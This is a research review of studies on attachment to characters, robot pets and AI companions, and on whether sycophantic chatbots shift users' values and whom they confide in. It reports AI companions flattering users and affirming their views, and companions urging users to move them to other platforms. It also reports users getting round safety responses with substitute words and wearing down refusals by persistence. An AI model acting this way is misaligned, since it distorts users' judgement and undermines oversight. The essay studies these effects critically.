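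White and Katsuno's study provides less evidence about ordinary owners than its subject suggests. A-FUN's employees outnumbered owners at the service. Ōi, the main informant, is a technology enthusiast who reads quantum physics and cybernetics, so he is hardly a typical user. White and Katsuno know his thinking well because they talked with him and others many times over about a year.

*Constructing a Social Life with Robots* (Kamino, Jung and Sabanović, 2024) draws on fieldwork in Japan with three robots: Sony's relaunched dog, aibo; a small talking humanoid called RoBoHoN; and a soft, wheeled creature called LOVOT. The lead author, Waki Kamino, visited homes, shops, cafés, owners' meet-ups and company events. She and her colleagues argue that a robot becomes social mainly through what people do together around it. Companies show customers how to behave with a robot and bring owners together,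 and owners then develop rituals such as birthday parties. Kamino reports in Tech Briefs' *People, Not Design Features, Make a Robot Social* that owners have "rich friend connections", some of which came about through the robots, although they are "sometimes portrayed as isolated, eccentric or lonely".

*Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo* (Miyazawa and Yoshie, 2026) describes much the same pattern among five people who had owned an aibo for over a year. Owners exchanged name cards for their robots at café events. They thought of themselves as raising the robot, and when it wandered off or paused as if thinking, they attributed this to its personality.

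Strong attachment brings fear of loss. For *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed 13 owners between May and November 2023. The owners were aged 31 to 76 and had lived with their robots for between four months and more than five years. Several were stockpiling spare parts. One woman had chosen an aibo over a real dog because she dreaded losing a pet, and now dreaded the day Sony would stop supporting the robot. Three friends had promised to look after each other's aibos if one of them died. Repairers at A-FUN keep the scratches on a robot's body because owners consider them part of their history with the robot.

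One couple in the study had inherited an aibo from the husband's mother, who had spent her last moments with it in a hospital that allowed no human visitors. The robot kept mistaking her son for her and came looking for her every day. The couple found this so hard to watch that they erased its memory. The wife told Kamino that she often worries about what will happen to the aibo when she dies. Then she laughed and said, "I turn its power on and off all the time at my convenience". The remark is good evidence that someone can be attached to a robot and still have a clear sense of what it is, partly because nobody had asked her to prove she knew the difference.

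### What happened when researchers took the robots away

Most of these studies describe attachments that were still going on. Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, looked at what happens when one ends. They lent RoBoHoN robots to older people in the north of Osaka prefecture for one to four months, then took them back. The 13 people in the analysis had an average age of 83 and some cognitive decline, and all but one lived alone at home. The robot, less than 20 centimetres tall, greeted them in the morning, sang, danced, told simple jokes and responded to words it recognised. The study was a small trial with interviews rather than an ethnography, but it measured people on the day they lost the robot and again two months later.

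Twelve of the 13 participants said they had felt lonely without the robot. Nine of them recovered within a week, and three took a month or longer. None regretted having had the robot. They felt about as close to it after two months as on the day it left, with average ratings of 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5. Over the same period, their ratings of general loneliness rose from 1.8 to 2.8 out of 5, which is hard to reconcile with such quick recoveries. Yamazaki and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's absence may not be the only reason for the rise. They had no comparison group and did not measure loneliness before the robot arrived.

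In a second questionnaire, participants rated how uncomfortable they felt about being close to others, on a scale from 1 to 7. They averaged 4.3 for other people and only 3.0 for the robot. Without an earlier measurement, we can't tell whether the undemanding robot had made human company seem harder or these people had always found others difficult. Their discomfort with people was still 4.3 two months after the robot left. That shows no sign of a rebound, though 13 people are too few to rule one out.

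Individual participants changed in opposite directions. One woman said she used to be shy, that talking to the robot had made her more open with others, and that this had lasted after it was gone. Another woman, who lived in a nursing home, also began to talk more to staff and residents, but a caregiver said she became more aggressive towards particular residents. She seemed to treat the robot as a supporter. After it left, she screamed more often than before, especially at night, and she still felt lonely two months later. The caregiver thought the home should not bring the robot back if it would be taken away again.

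The results probably understate how much people minded the loan ending. Yamazaki and colleagues could not include three other participants because they bought their own robots when it ended. These three may well have been among the most attached.

### A more worried reading

The psychologist and sociologist Sherry Turkle has studied people's relationships with computers and robots for decades, and she is much less comfortable with what she has seen. The subtitle of her book *Alone Together* (2011), "Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other", summarises her argument. In an earlier paper that Yamazaki and colleagues quote, she and her co-authors wrote that the prospect of grandparents and children telling a robot they love it and hearing the same in return "does not feel completely comfortable", because it raises the question of how much authenticity people should require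 of technology. The philosopher Robert Sparrow went further in 2002, arguing that to benefit much from a robot pet, people must "systematically delude themselves" about what it is.

The fieldwork contradicts Sparrow's claim. The woman who switches her aibo off when it suits her is fond of it without being deluded. When the subject of deception came up in Yamazaki's study, one participant's daughter said, "For us, it is a robot, but not a mere robot." Sparrow did allow that the mistake might be unconscious. No interview could rule that out, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against his claim.

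Turkle's worry is harder to dismiss because it concerns what people expect of each other, and someone can know exactly what a robot is and still lower those expectations. The ethnographies offer some support for her. Watanabe likes a marriage in which he doesn't have to consider anyone else's wishes, and a couple whom Kamino interviewed chose a robot over a living pet because it carried less "emotional risk". But the meet-ups, the promises between friends and the shy woman who became more sociable are evidence against her view. To test Turkle's argument, researchers would need to ask people what they expect of friends and partners before they become attached to a character or robot and again years later, which none of these researchers did.

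### How much the fieldwork can support

These studies support the idea that people can be strongly attached to a character or robot pet while keeping a clear sense of fiction and an active social life. This seems secure as a claim about some people, because several researchers working separately met people who manage it. It is far less certain that most people do, or that their values stay the same.

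The most isolated users, whom critics worry about most, are also the hardest for ethnographers to meet. Kamino and colleagues found the 13 owners in the interview study through earlier fieldwork that had included meet-ups and company events. Miyazawa and Yoshie recruited through social media communities and personal networks. It is not surprising that owners found through such communities have friends. A man who plays alone at home and never goes to Akihabara would not appear in Galbraith's book. The samples also depend on who agrees to take part, and Kondo gives interviews partly because he wants people like him to be visible.

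People also have reasons to describe themselves favourably. Outsiders often accuse fans of confusing fantasy with reality, so fans have good cause to insist that they don't. What people do and say in passing is more convincing, and ethnography is better than a survey at recording it. But offhand remarks are mostly evidence about beliefs, and a person's behaviour at a café is unlikely to show whether they value candour less than they did ten years ago.

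The lack of earlier measurements matters most. Kondo, Sachi and the aibo owners were all already attached when researchers met them. People tend to remember their past selves in ways that fit who they are now, which could hide a slow change. Miyazawa and Yoshie call for studies that follow owners over time.

Nearly all of this fieldwork comes from Japan, where districts cater to fans and temples have long held services for objects such as worn-out sewing needles. White and Katsuno warn against explaining attachment to robots by a timeless Japanese belief in spirits. They think people learn the ability to enjoy a robot. If they are right, people elsewhere could learn it too, but might not have the same help, because many of the fans and owners in these studies had shops, events and friends to learn from.

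### Characters, robots and AI companions compared

Even a perfect study of fans would only partly apply to AI companions, which differ from characters and robot pets in four ways that are relevant to value drift.

| | Characters in games | Robot pets | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they answer? | Only with lines someone wrote in advance | With movements, sounds or simple phrases | Yes, on almost any subject |
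| Do they adapt? | The story branches, but the script is fixed | They learn habits and recognise people | Replies can draw on memories and a profile of the user |
| Do they agree? | Not always, and the player can fail | aibo has no opinions, and RoBoHoN has stock phrases | Usually, sometimes when they shouldn't |
| Do others share them? | Yes, with thousands of fans | Friends can meet the robot | Rarely, as most conversations are private |

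Because a character's lines are fixed, fans have to supply much of the relationship themselves, and many of them know it. Sachi's favourite character has never heard of her family, but an AI companion can learn about them and tell her that her sister is in the wrong. It may also say that it has missed her or that it has feelings. The fans Galbraith studied had to remember that a character was a drawing, and nothing in the drawing suggested otherwise. Users of a relationship-seeking companion have a harder task, because they have to maintain the same distinction against what the companion itself says. Interviews with users of conversational AI suggest that many do so.

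Robots adapt to their owners, sometimes enough to cause pain, as the aibo that kept searching for a dead woman did. Sony designed the original AIBO to develop through four stages, from infancy to adulthood, and its personality depended on how its owner treated it. A robot dog learns whom to greet and which tricks to perform, but it does not learn its owner's views on politics or marriage and repeat them back, nor can a game character. In the toy model, an adviser with a fixed opinion moved the woman much less than one that followed her. Years of devotion to a scripted character are closer to the fixed case, so the fact that fans seem much the same afterwards would not be very reassuring about a companion that follows its user.

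The makers of older companions also designed them to resist users sometimes. Romance games can end in failure, so players have to earn a happy ending. AIBO's engineers rewrote Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that their robot would love its owner but sometimes say "nasty things" back. White and Katsuno report that this unpredictability was essential to making it seem alive. RoBoHoN was more obliging. One woman in Yamazaki's study said that it agreed with her when she talked about her distress, which helped her relax. The nursing home resident who became more aggressive also felt that the robot was on her side, and staff noticed that it would answer for her when they asked her questions. Hers is a single case, reported by a caregiver, and a robot with so few phrases can't have argued her into anything. Still, it resembles what critics of sycophancy predict more than any other case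 in this literature, and it involved the most agreeable of the devices.

Having the same character or robot pet in common may matter as much as agreement. Two fans of the same character have read the same script, so if one develops an odd idea about him, the other can say so. Friends who visit an aibo owner can see how the dog behaves. These friends usually share the attachment, so they are unlikely to question it, but they do provide company and a second opinion. Some Replika users join online forums, where other members will understand why a user is fond of her companion but won't have read her conversations with it unless she shows them.

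## The case that users shape their companions and know what they are doing

Many users of AI companions reject the idea that their companion is changing them without their noticing. They say they choose its character, correct it when it goes wrong, know that it is software and are better off for having it. If they are right, much of what critics call drift is change that users chose, which would not count as value drift.

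The evidence comes mostly from interviews and online communities. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey, interviews of 60 to 80 minutes with 13 people, and 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI. Most of the 502 survey responses were spam, and the researchers kept 43. The interviewees had been with their companions for ten months on average. None had set out to find a romantic partner, and several had only wanted help with job applications or creative writing.

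*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts. About 10% described a relationship that began by accident, and 6.5% described one that the user had sought out. So the typical member got to know a partner while doing something else and began shaping it later, rather than designing one from scratch.

### How users steer a companion

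The most direct way to shape a companion is to write custom instructions. Others prefer to discover a character through conversation, and some feel it would be wrong to dictate one. One person Lee and colleagues interviewed let her companion define his own identity and hesitated to control him. Another refused to use tricks to get round a model's restrictions, because that would be like hacking the companion.

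Feedback is a gentler way to steer a companion. One forum member advised others to object to replies that sound wrong and praise the ones that sound right. These comments become part of the text that shapes later replies. Users also ask a companion to describe its own style, save the description, which one user calls "voice DNA", and paste it back in when the replies start to sound like a default chatbot. Another user wrote a document listing a companion's mood, health, hunger and quality of sleep. The companion generates a random number for each before they talk, so that she isn't the same every day.

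For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people, half ChatGPT users and half Replika users, who had all spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot for at least a month. They then interviewed 15 from each group. Survey respondents ranked themselves as the biggest influence on the relationship, ahead of the companion and the company that runs it. The paper gives examples of this control. One woman, aged 40, kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. Another, aged 50, asked her Replika whether someone who loved her unconditionally ought to tell her to delete the app. It answered that it wanted a holiday from her for a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory.

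### What users do when the model changes

A company can undo users' work on their companions overnight. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, withdrew GPT-4o, the model many of these companions ran on. It brought GPT-4o back for a time after users complained. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classed about a sixth of the posts they studied as being about coping with updates and loss. One user had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to the old model. Users were similarly distressed when Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in 2023. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), Luka acted after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority and began restoring the feature within weeks.

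Lee and colleagues measured how the forum's mood changed around the release of GPT-5, using the emotional associations of the words people posted. Before the release, the language had been growing slightly more positive and more suggestive of control. Both trends reversed afterwards, with little immediate drop and tiny daily changes. The forum also grew from about 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn's team described it to over 75,000 when Lee's did, so newcomers may account for some of the shift.

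Few people gave up. Users repeated "anchor words", phrases and shared jokes they associated with the companion's old manner, until the replies sounded familiar again. One wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off a safety response. Some added to their instructions that they knew the relationship was a simulation. Others moved the companion to Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer by copying over its instructions and months of saved memories. One interviewee reported that hers still said all the same things on Grok, "maybe a little less poetic".

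These moves are good evidence that users author their companions, because a companion that survives a change of company must exist largely in its user's files. They also mean that a developer who makes a model less agreeable can't count on keeping its users. But not everyone wanted the old behaviour back. One survey respondent was pleased that after the update her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

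### What users believe about their companions

Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for a recurring pattern in which people feel deeply attached to a chatbot without granting it real human qualities. A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her. He took her for walks in a real park, on his phone, but called this world make-believe. Devoted fans draw a similar line between cartoon characters and real people. Knowing how a chatbot works needn't weaken the attachment. One member of the Reddit forum regularly questioned her companion about the code and probabilities behind his answers, and said this had made her feelings stronger.

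The survey offers some evidence that users can love a companion without overrating it. Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (*d* = 1.31) and were much more willing to confide in it. But the two groups trusted their chatbot's competence, for instance its advice about work, to almost the same degree (*d* = 0.05). Greater affection apparently did not bring greater trust in the chatbot's judgement on practical matters, though this may be different for personal advice, such as how to handle a quarrel with a sister.

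Other findings fit the argument less well. In the same survey, 27.7% of Replika users thought that some AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Depounti and Natale (2025), in *Wild dreams and small routines*, interviewed 20 women who used Replika at least once a day and found that many of them held both views at once. A woman they call Melissa knew that her Replika's job was fictional and enjoyed its enthusiasm for mopping the floor. Another said she knew that hers was an AI and then called it "semi-sentient". A third considered hers a new species, not just a program. When Replika began stating that it was an AI without feelings, some took this as a sign that it had feelings its makers had forbidden it to express.

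The figures from the Reddit forum are less alarming than they look. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that only 1.9% of posts clearly distinguished the companion from a human, while 42.2% showed strong suspension of disbelief. But the forum bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, so members have few chances to say what they believe. The posts were also classified by a language model, whose labels showed only moderate agreement with those of a second model.

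Another problem with relying on users' knowledge that they are talking to software is that this knowledge can make them trust its agreement more. One woman in Depounti and Natale's study, whom they call Taniyah, thought her Replika reasoned better than people because it lacked their hormones and biases. "He has an objective view; he can see both sides," she said. But a sycophantic model tends to favour the user's side.

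### What users say they gained and lost

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships with AI that had begun when they were between 18 and 25. The interviews lasted about an hour. Twelve participants then chose and explained screenshots of important moments from their chat histories, and another shared a full log.

Most participants were positive overall. A 21-year-old woman who had spent a summer texting a Replika said its pep talks gave her the confidence to approach people at college, where she made many good friends. Another participant learned to say when she was upset instead of letting it build up. Several had a clearer idea of what they wanted from a partner. One woman whose companion acted possessively resolved to watch for that in the men she dated.

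The same people often reported problems too. During her summer with Replika, the 21-year-old stopped joining calls with her friends and had to put her phone in a drawer to study. A woman from a family prone to anger said her Character.AI companion had taught her to pause and breathe before reacting. She also called the relationship an addiction, and said she now found it hard to comfort anyone else because she was so used to being comforted. Seven of the 16 broke up with their companions, and five of those went back. One said trying to live without hers felt "like taking drugs".

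Some accounts were unfavourable to human partners. A 22-year-old man now wanted a girlfriend who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. A 19-year-old compared the women he met to Grok, which he called a perfect model. The most drastic change was in a 20-year-old woman who felt she had already had her ideal relationship, with an AI. She thought she could now accept any marriage her family arranged, even one without love. Another woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend and didn't consider this a big problem, but Chen and Hiniker did not interview him.

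It can be hard to tell whether an effect is a benefit or a harm. One man credited his companion with easing his anxiety so much that he stopped both his medication and his therapy, and he counted this as a benefit. Chen and Hiniker are more worried, because it is better for patients to make such decisions with a therapist.

Studies of older users also report large benefits. All 15 Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed said it had helped their mental health. The woman with two Replikas had a visible disability and had almost stopped leaving home. She used one of them to write a plan for going out, which included texting it if she needed help. About a third of interviewees across both chatbots also described harm, such as shame about the relationship. Of the Reddit posts, 25.4% reported a clear net benefit and 3.0% a clear net harm, but people who gave up on AI companions unhappily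 are unlikely to write popular posts in a forum that celebrates such companions.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, suggest that the results vary so much because a companion intensifies the emotional state its user is already in. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community. The idea could explain why a shy student and a desperately lonely one fare differently. But it fits good, neutral and bad outcomes, so testing it would require measuring people's emotional state before they start using a companion.

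### Does authorship protect users?

In principle, a user who controls the persona can ask for honesty, and some users value it. Several people in the study by Lee and colleagues remembered being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship, and disagreement made companions seem more authentic to them. In the toy model of drift, a companion that held to its own view moved the woman much less than one that followed her, and a user who writes the persona could choose the steadier kind.

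However, people also use their control to remove resistance. An 18-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her DeepSeek companion that she loved it, and it replied that she should love someone in the real world. For three or four days she kept declaring her love and saying that the refusals hurt her, until it gave in. A member of the Reddit forum met similar resistance when he proposed marriage to his companion. It said that a relationship between a human and an AI could never work, so he courted it until it relented. Both users believed they had won over a reluctant partner, but they had also shown that their companions would give in if they kept pushing, which most people would not.

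A 71-year-old retired social scientist, who used Replika himself, explained the objection to Manoli and colleagues. He said an AI can offer to be a person's other half, which removes the negotiation through which people grow: "Everything about her echoes everything from you." Another user in the study, a divorced man of 43, praised his Replika for much the same quality. He called her a "blank slate" without the baggage that human partners bring, and had stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met her.

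Other users and the companions themselves also shape how companions behave. In Chen and Hiniker's study, another user had created the possessive companion, and the woman who talked to it had never read the book it came from. Some of Lee's interviewees had companions that wrote their own custom instructions, or took the main part in organising the files that recorded the relationship. Companions also urged users to move them to another platform. Letting a system draft the rules for its own behaviour is a weak safeguard against its gradual influence on the user.

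Users can choose a persona without choosing how it will affect them. Someone who asks for a warm partner who is always on her side has chosen the tone of the replies, but not the opinions she will hold after a year of reading them. One of Lee's interviewees left a religion and attributed this partly to the companion's influence. She might have decided through honest discussion, or because she heard her doubts affirmed every night, and the fact that she set up the companion herself wouldn't settle which.

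So shaping a companion probably protects users who set it up to disagree with them, but does little for those who want to avoid disagreement. We can't tell from these studies how many users are in each group.

### Can people notice slow change in themselves?

Users can sometimes tell how an AI is affecting them. A 32-year-old mother told Manoli and colleagues that she had started using ChatGPT for her studies, came to rely on it for everything, and felt she could no longer think for herself. She then began monitoring her young son's use of it. One Reddit user could predict the companion's next line and found that its sweet words, once comforting, had begun to sound hollow. This is a small piece of evidence that people may discount constant agreement as they get used to it.

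But these people noticed lost skills, lost time or boredom. A changed belief is harder to spot, because it feels like having learned something. The 19-year-old who measured people against Grok thought he had become a better judge of character. An outsider might say his standards had become impossible, and his report fits either description. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion had always given her what seemed like the right answer, but she didn't know whether it was right "or just the answer I wanted to hear".

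Pang and colleagues found a hint that people slowly change how they regard the relationship itself. They asked each of their 30 interviewees whether it was virtual or real. Of the 19 who had been involved with AI for ten months or less, 11 called it simply virtual. Of the 11 with longer experience, only one did, and five said that it had gone from virtual to real. They may have changed their minds over time, or people who thought of the relationship as a game may have tended to lose interest within the first year and so were missing from the longer-term group.

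Following the same people over time avoids that problem. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions and gave them an unfamiliar chatbot to talk to as well. At first they saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Users' perceptions of a chatbot can therefore shift within weeks, even when they did not choose that chatbot, though this doesn't show that their values shifted too.

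Retrospective interviews have a more basic weakness because people tend to take up companions when life is going badly. Chen and Hiniker's participants were facing exams, break-ups or a lonely period at university. Such troubles often pass by themselves, and people who feel better afterwards may credit whatever they were doing at the time. Similarly, someone who was already losing interest in her boyfriend might blame the AI. People between 18 and 25 also change a good deal without using a companion, and the student who made friends at college might have made them anyway. Chen and Hiniker say explicitly that they report what participants perceived, not what the relationships caused.

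Chat histories could fill part of the gap, because they record what a user thought at the time. A researcher could compare how a woman described her sister in January and in December, and read what the companion had said in between. The study would still lack a comparison group, but it would not depend on her memory of her earlier views. Many users keep very large archives on the platform and in Google Docs or note-taking apps, but they also prune them to save space, often with the companion's help.

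## Does regular use change whom people want to confide in?

Several research teams have now run trials with comparison groups, which interviews lack. The preference they have measured best is whom people want to talk to about their personal lives. A change in this preference could affect a friendship or a marriage well before anyone's deeper values changed. In the trials that measured willingness to confide in an AI, people who discussed personal matters with one became more willing to do so again. The average shifts are mostly small, and nobody has yet shown that they last.

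### After one conversation

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6, and the combined analysis covers 944 people. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

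Most participants already preferred an AI before the chat, including about 68% of those who went on to talk to an AI and about 62% of those who went on to talk to a person. The share preferring an AI rose by only two percentage points after a chat with an AI, and fell by 17 points after a chat with a person. This before-and-after comparison is rough, because the alternative to AI changed from "another participant" to "a human stranger", and no group skipped the conversation. Still, most of the gap between the two groups after the chat seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it less daunting than they had expected. On a seven-point scale, they rated their partner 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected a human to be.

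The AI exceeded expectations too, by about 1.1 points for emotional support. People who had wanted a human but got an AI rated its support about as highly as those who had wanted an AI had expected to. But participants enjoyed the AI more than a human only if they had asked for an AI. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the AI's replies for empathy and found no difference between replies to people who had asked for an AI and replies to those who hadn't. Those who had asked for one probably took similar replies more favourably.

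The human listeners were also a fairly weak comparison. They typed about 15 words at a time, while the AI typed about 57, and they knew nothing about the person they were talking to. A friend might have done much better. Participants also answered the question about next time immediately after the conversation.

### After a month of daily conversations

To study a longer period, Shi and colleagues reanalysed a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had run. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported its results. The 981 participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to a daily personal topic, a daily non-personal topic or a free choice of topic.

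In a month-long trial, Fang and colleagues found that the assigned voice and subject had no significant effects on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but that may be because people who were already struggling used it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how a month of use compares with none.

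Shi and colleagues looked at participants' answers, on the first and last days, to a question about whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". Participants could tick more than one of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference.

| Assigned subject | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
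| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The most useful comparison is with the non-personal group, whose members also talked to ChatGPT every day but were no more inclined to confide in it at the end of the month than at the start. So getting used to a chatbot does not seem to be enough to make people want to confide in it. The personal group's preference for AI grew by about 13 percentage points more than the non-personal group's, and its preference for humans fell by about nine points more. Nearly three quarters of the personal group would still choose a human, and at least 15% must have ticked both options, since the shares choosing a human and choosing AI add up to more than 100%.

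The open-ended group, the closest to everyday use, moved towards AI almost as much as the personal group. Yet only about 10% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Occasional personal conversations may be enough to produce the shift, or people may grow to like a chatbot more when they can choose the subject. The open-ended group's move away from humans was not significantly larger than the non-personal group's.

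Worryingly, the table shows that the groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Dropout might explain it, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the requirements for the analysis. If people who disliked confiding in an AI were more likely to leave the personal group, those who stayed would have been unusually open to it, and the shift would look bigger than it was. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but could not adjust for how the people who left would have answered at the end.

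They also used language models to identify 13 kinds of behaviour in the month's messages, and 12 of these predicted a preference for AI at the end. Users whose feelings the AI validated one standard deviation more often had about twice the odds of choosing AI. But the amount of validation was not randomly assigned, and a user who warms to a chatbot for some other reason will probably tell it more about their feelings and so receive more validation.

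A smaller study from the summer of 2024 suggests that the shift may be limited to certain kinds of support. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss social and emotional matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. At the end, both groups rated how their comfort with AI had changed, from −2 (much less comfortable) to 2 (much more). The first group reported a bigger increase than the second in comfort with seeking personal help (0.45 against 0.07) and advice on difficult social situations (0.64 against 0.08), but not companionship (−0.21 against −0.15).

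By then, 40% of them agreed they felt attached to their AI, and one said they had cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT. But the two groups did not differ significantly in dependence on AI or in how much they liked spending time with people. For most participants, the AI seems to have become more of an adviser than a friend.

### What an agreeable AI adds

These studies compare people who talk to an AI about their lives with people who do so less or not at all. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, instead varied how much the AI agreed. They ran five studies with a total of 3,075 American adults, including the three-week trial whose participants became less satisfied with their social lives. All five were about personal advice and used GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version supported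 whatever the user thought. The neutral version took no side, because a second pass removed any affirming language from its replies.

Three short studies suggest how AI that agrees with users might compete with their friends. In one, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on, then rated how important different kinds of support would be from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted much more emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and validation (*d* = 0.64) from the person, but about the same amount of practical advice from either. Another 391 people each discussed their situation with an AI. They rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and validation (*d* = 0.73), but no better for practical advice. So agreement adds the kinds of support that people mainly want from each other.

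In the remaining short study, 592 people talked to one of the AIs and then imagined raising the same matter with the person they would normally go to. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to have to work harder to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). Someone who tells an agreeable AI about a quarrel might never mention it to a friend, because they no longer feel the need to. The effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not check whether participants later had the conversation.

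In the three-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it, choosing from 16 topics, each involving something unwise the user had done or was thinking of doing, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. These topics probably made the difference between the AIs larger than it would be in ordinary use, where agreement is often harmless.

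Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, a small effect (*d* = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.20).

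The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people, in intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one might be wrong), or in how well they felt other people understood them. But the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by people, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction was lower because friends seem less special when a chatbot makes people feel almost as well understood.

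The researchers' statistical analysis fits that explanation but cannot establish it, because they randomly assigned the AI and not the feeling of being understood. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they tested whether a sycophantic AI turns users against the people they complain about. The AI did not make users blame the other person more after a single conversation, but the experiment did not test whether it would after 12.

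It's also unclear whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because satisfaction was a weekly question and the people without an AI answered only the first and last surveys. The weekly question about advice asked about the participant's assigned chatbot. People who like their chatbot will be more inclined to consult it, without necessarily thinking any differently about AI in general.

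The timing doesn't look much like drift either, since the difference in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted. Participants' sense that the AI understood them did keep growing, and it grew faster in the sycophantic group, even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations. A companion that remembers its user might have a larger effect, but we can't tell from this trial how much larger.

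In the last of the five studies, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity. Most users therefore won't choose a more candid AI just because one is available.

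### Do people act on the preference?

People who say they would turn to an AI may not do so. The best evidence on what people do afterwards comes from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), which randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. Because the word games weren't social, this trial comes closer than the others to measuring the effect of having a companion.

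The study found no significant differences between Replika users and word-game players in loneliness, overall social health, or how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. But Replika users reported a stronger desire for support, company or someone to talk to "right now". After a week, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for word-game players. The difference was similar after two weeks but no longer significant after three. Participants weren't asked whose company they wanted, so Replika may have made its users want human contact or reminded them that they lacked it. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a companion quickly satisfies the need for other people.

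Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships. But their scores on a separate scale of social health were no different from other people's. They may have noticed effects the scale didn't measure, or they may have overestimated the chatbot's benefits because they liked it.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 Replika users who replied, only 14 (22%) had kept using it after the trial, and just six were still using it. Of the 65 word-game players who replied, 40 (62%) had kept playing. Word games are popular anyway, so the more surprising result is that so few people wanted to keep their companion after three weeks of daily conversation. Some may have moved to another chatbot, which the question would not have captured. This is the only one of these trials that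 checked on people after they were free to stop. The trials that found a shift towards AI asked their last questions when the assigned use ended, so nobody knows whether those preferences would have faded too.

So many people stopped partly because they had been paid to take part. Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 for completing the study, plus bonuses for regular use, and Chandra's team gave its daily users a $115 gift card. Paying people to use an AI makes a fair comparison possible, because the groups then include people who would never have downloaded one. But the results are then averages over many people with little interest in companions. About 71% of the participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used a companion chatbot. People who seek out a companion might change more, or most of their change might have happened before they joined a study.

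Lonely users are a particular concern. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with small social networks who turn to companions for emotional support have lower well-being. In the randomised trials, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effects among people with weaker social networks. Guingrich and Graziano found none among their more vulnerable Replika users, but that group had only 31 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

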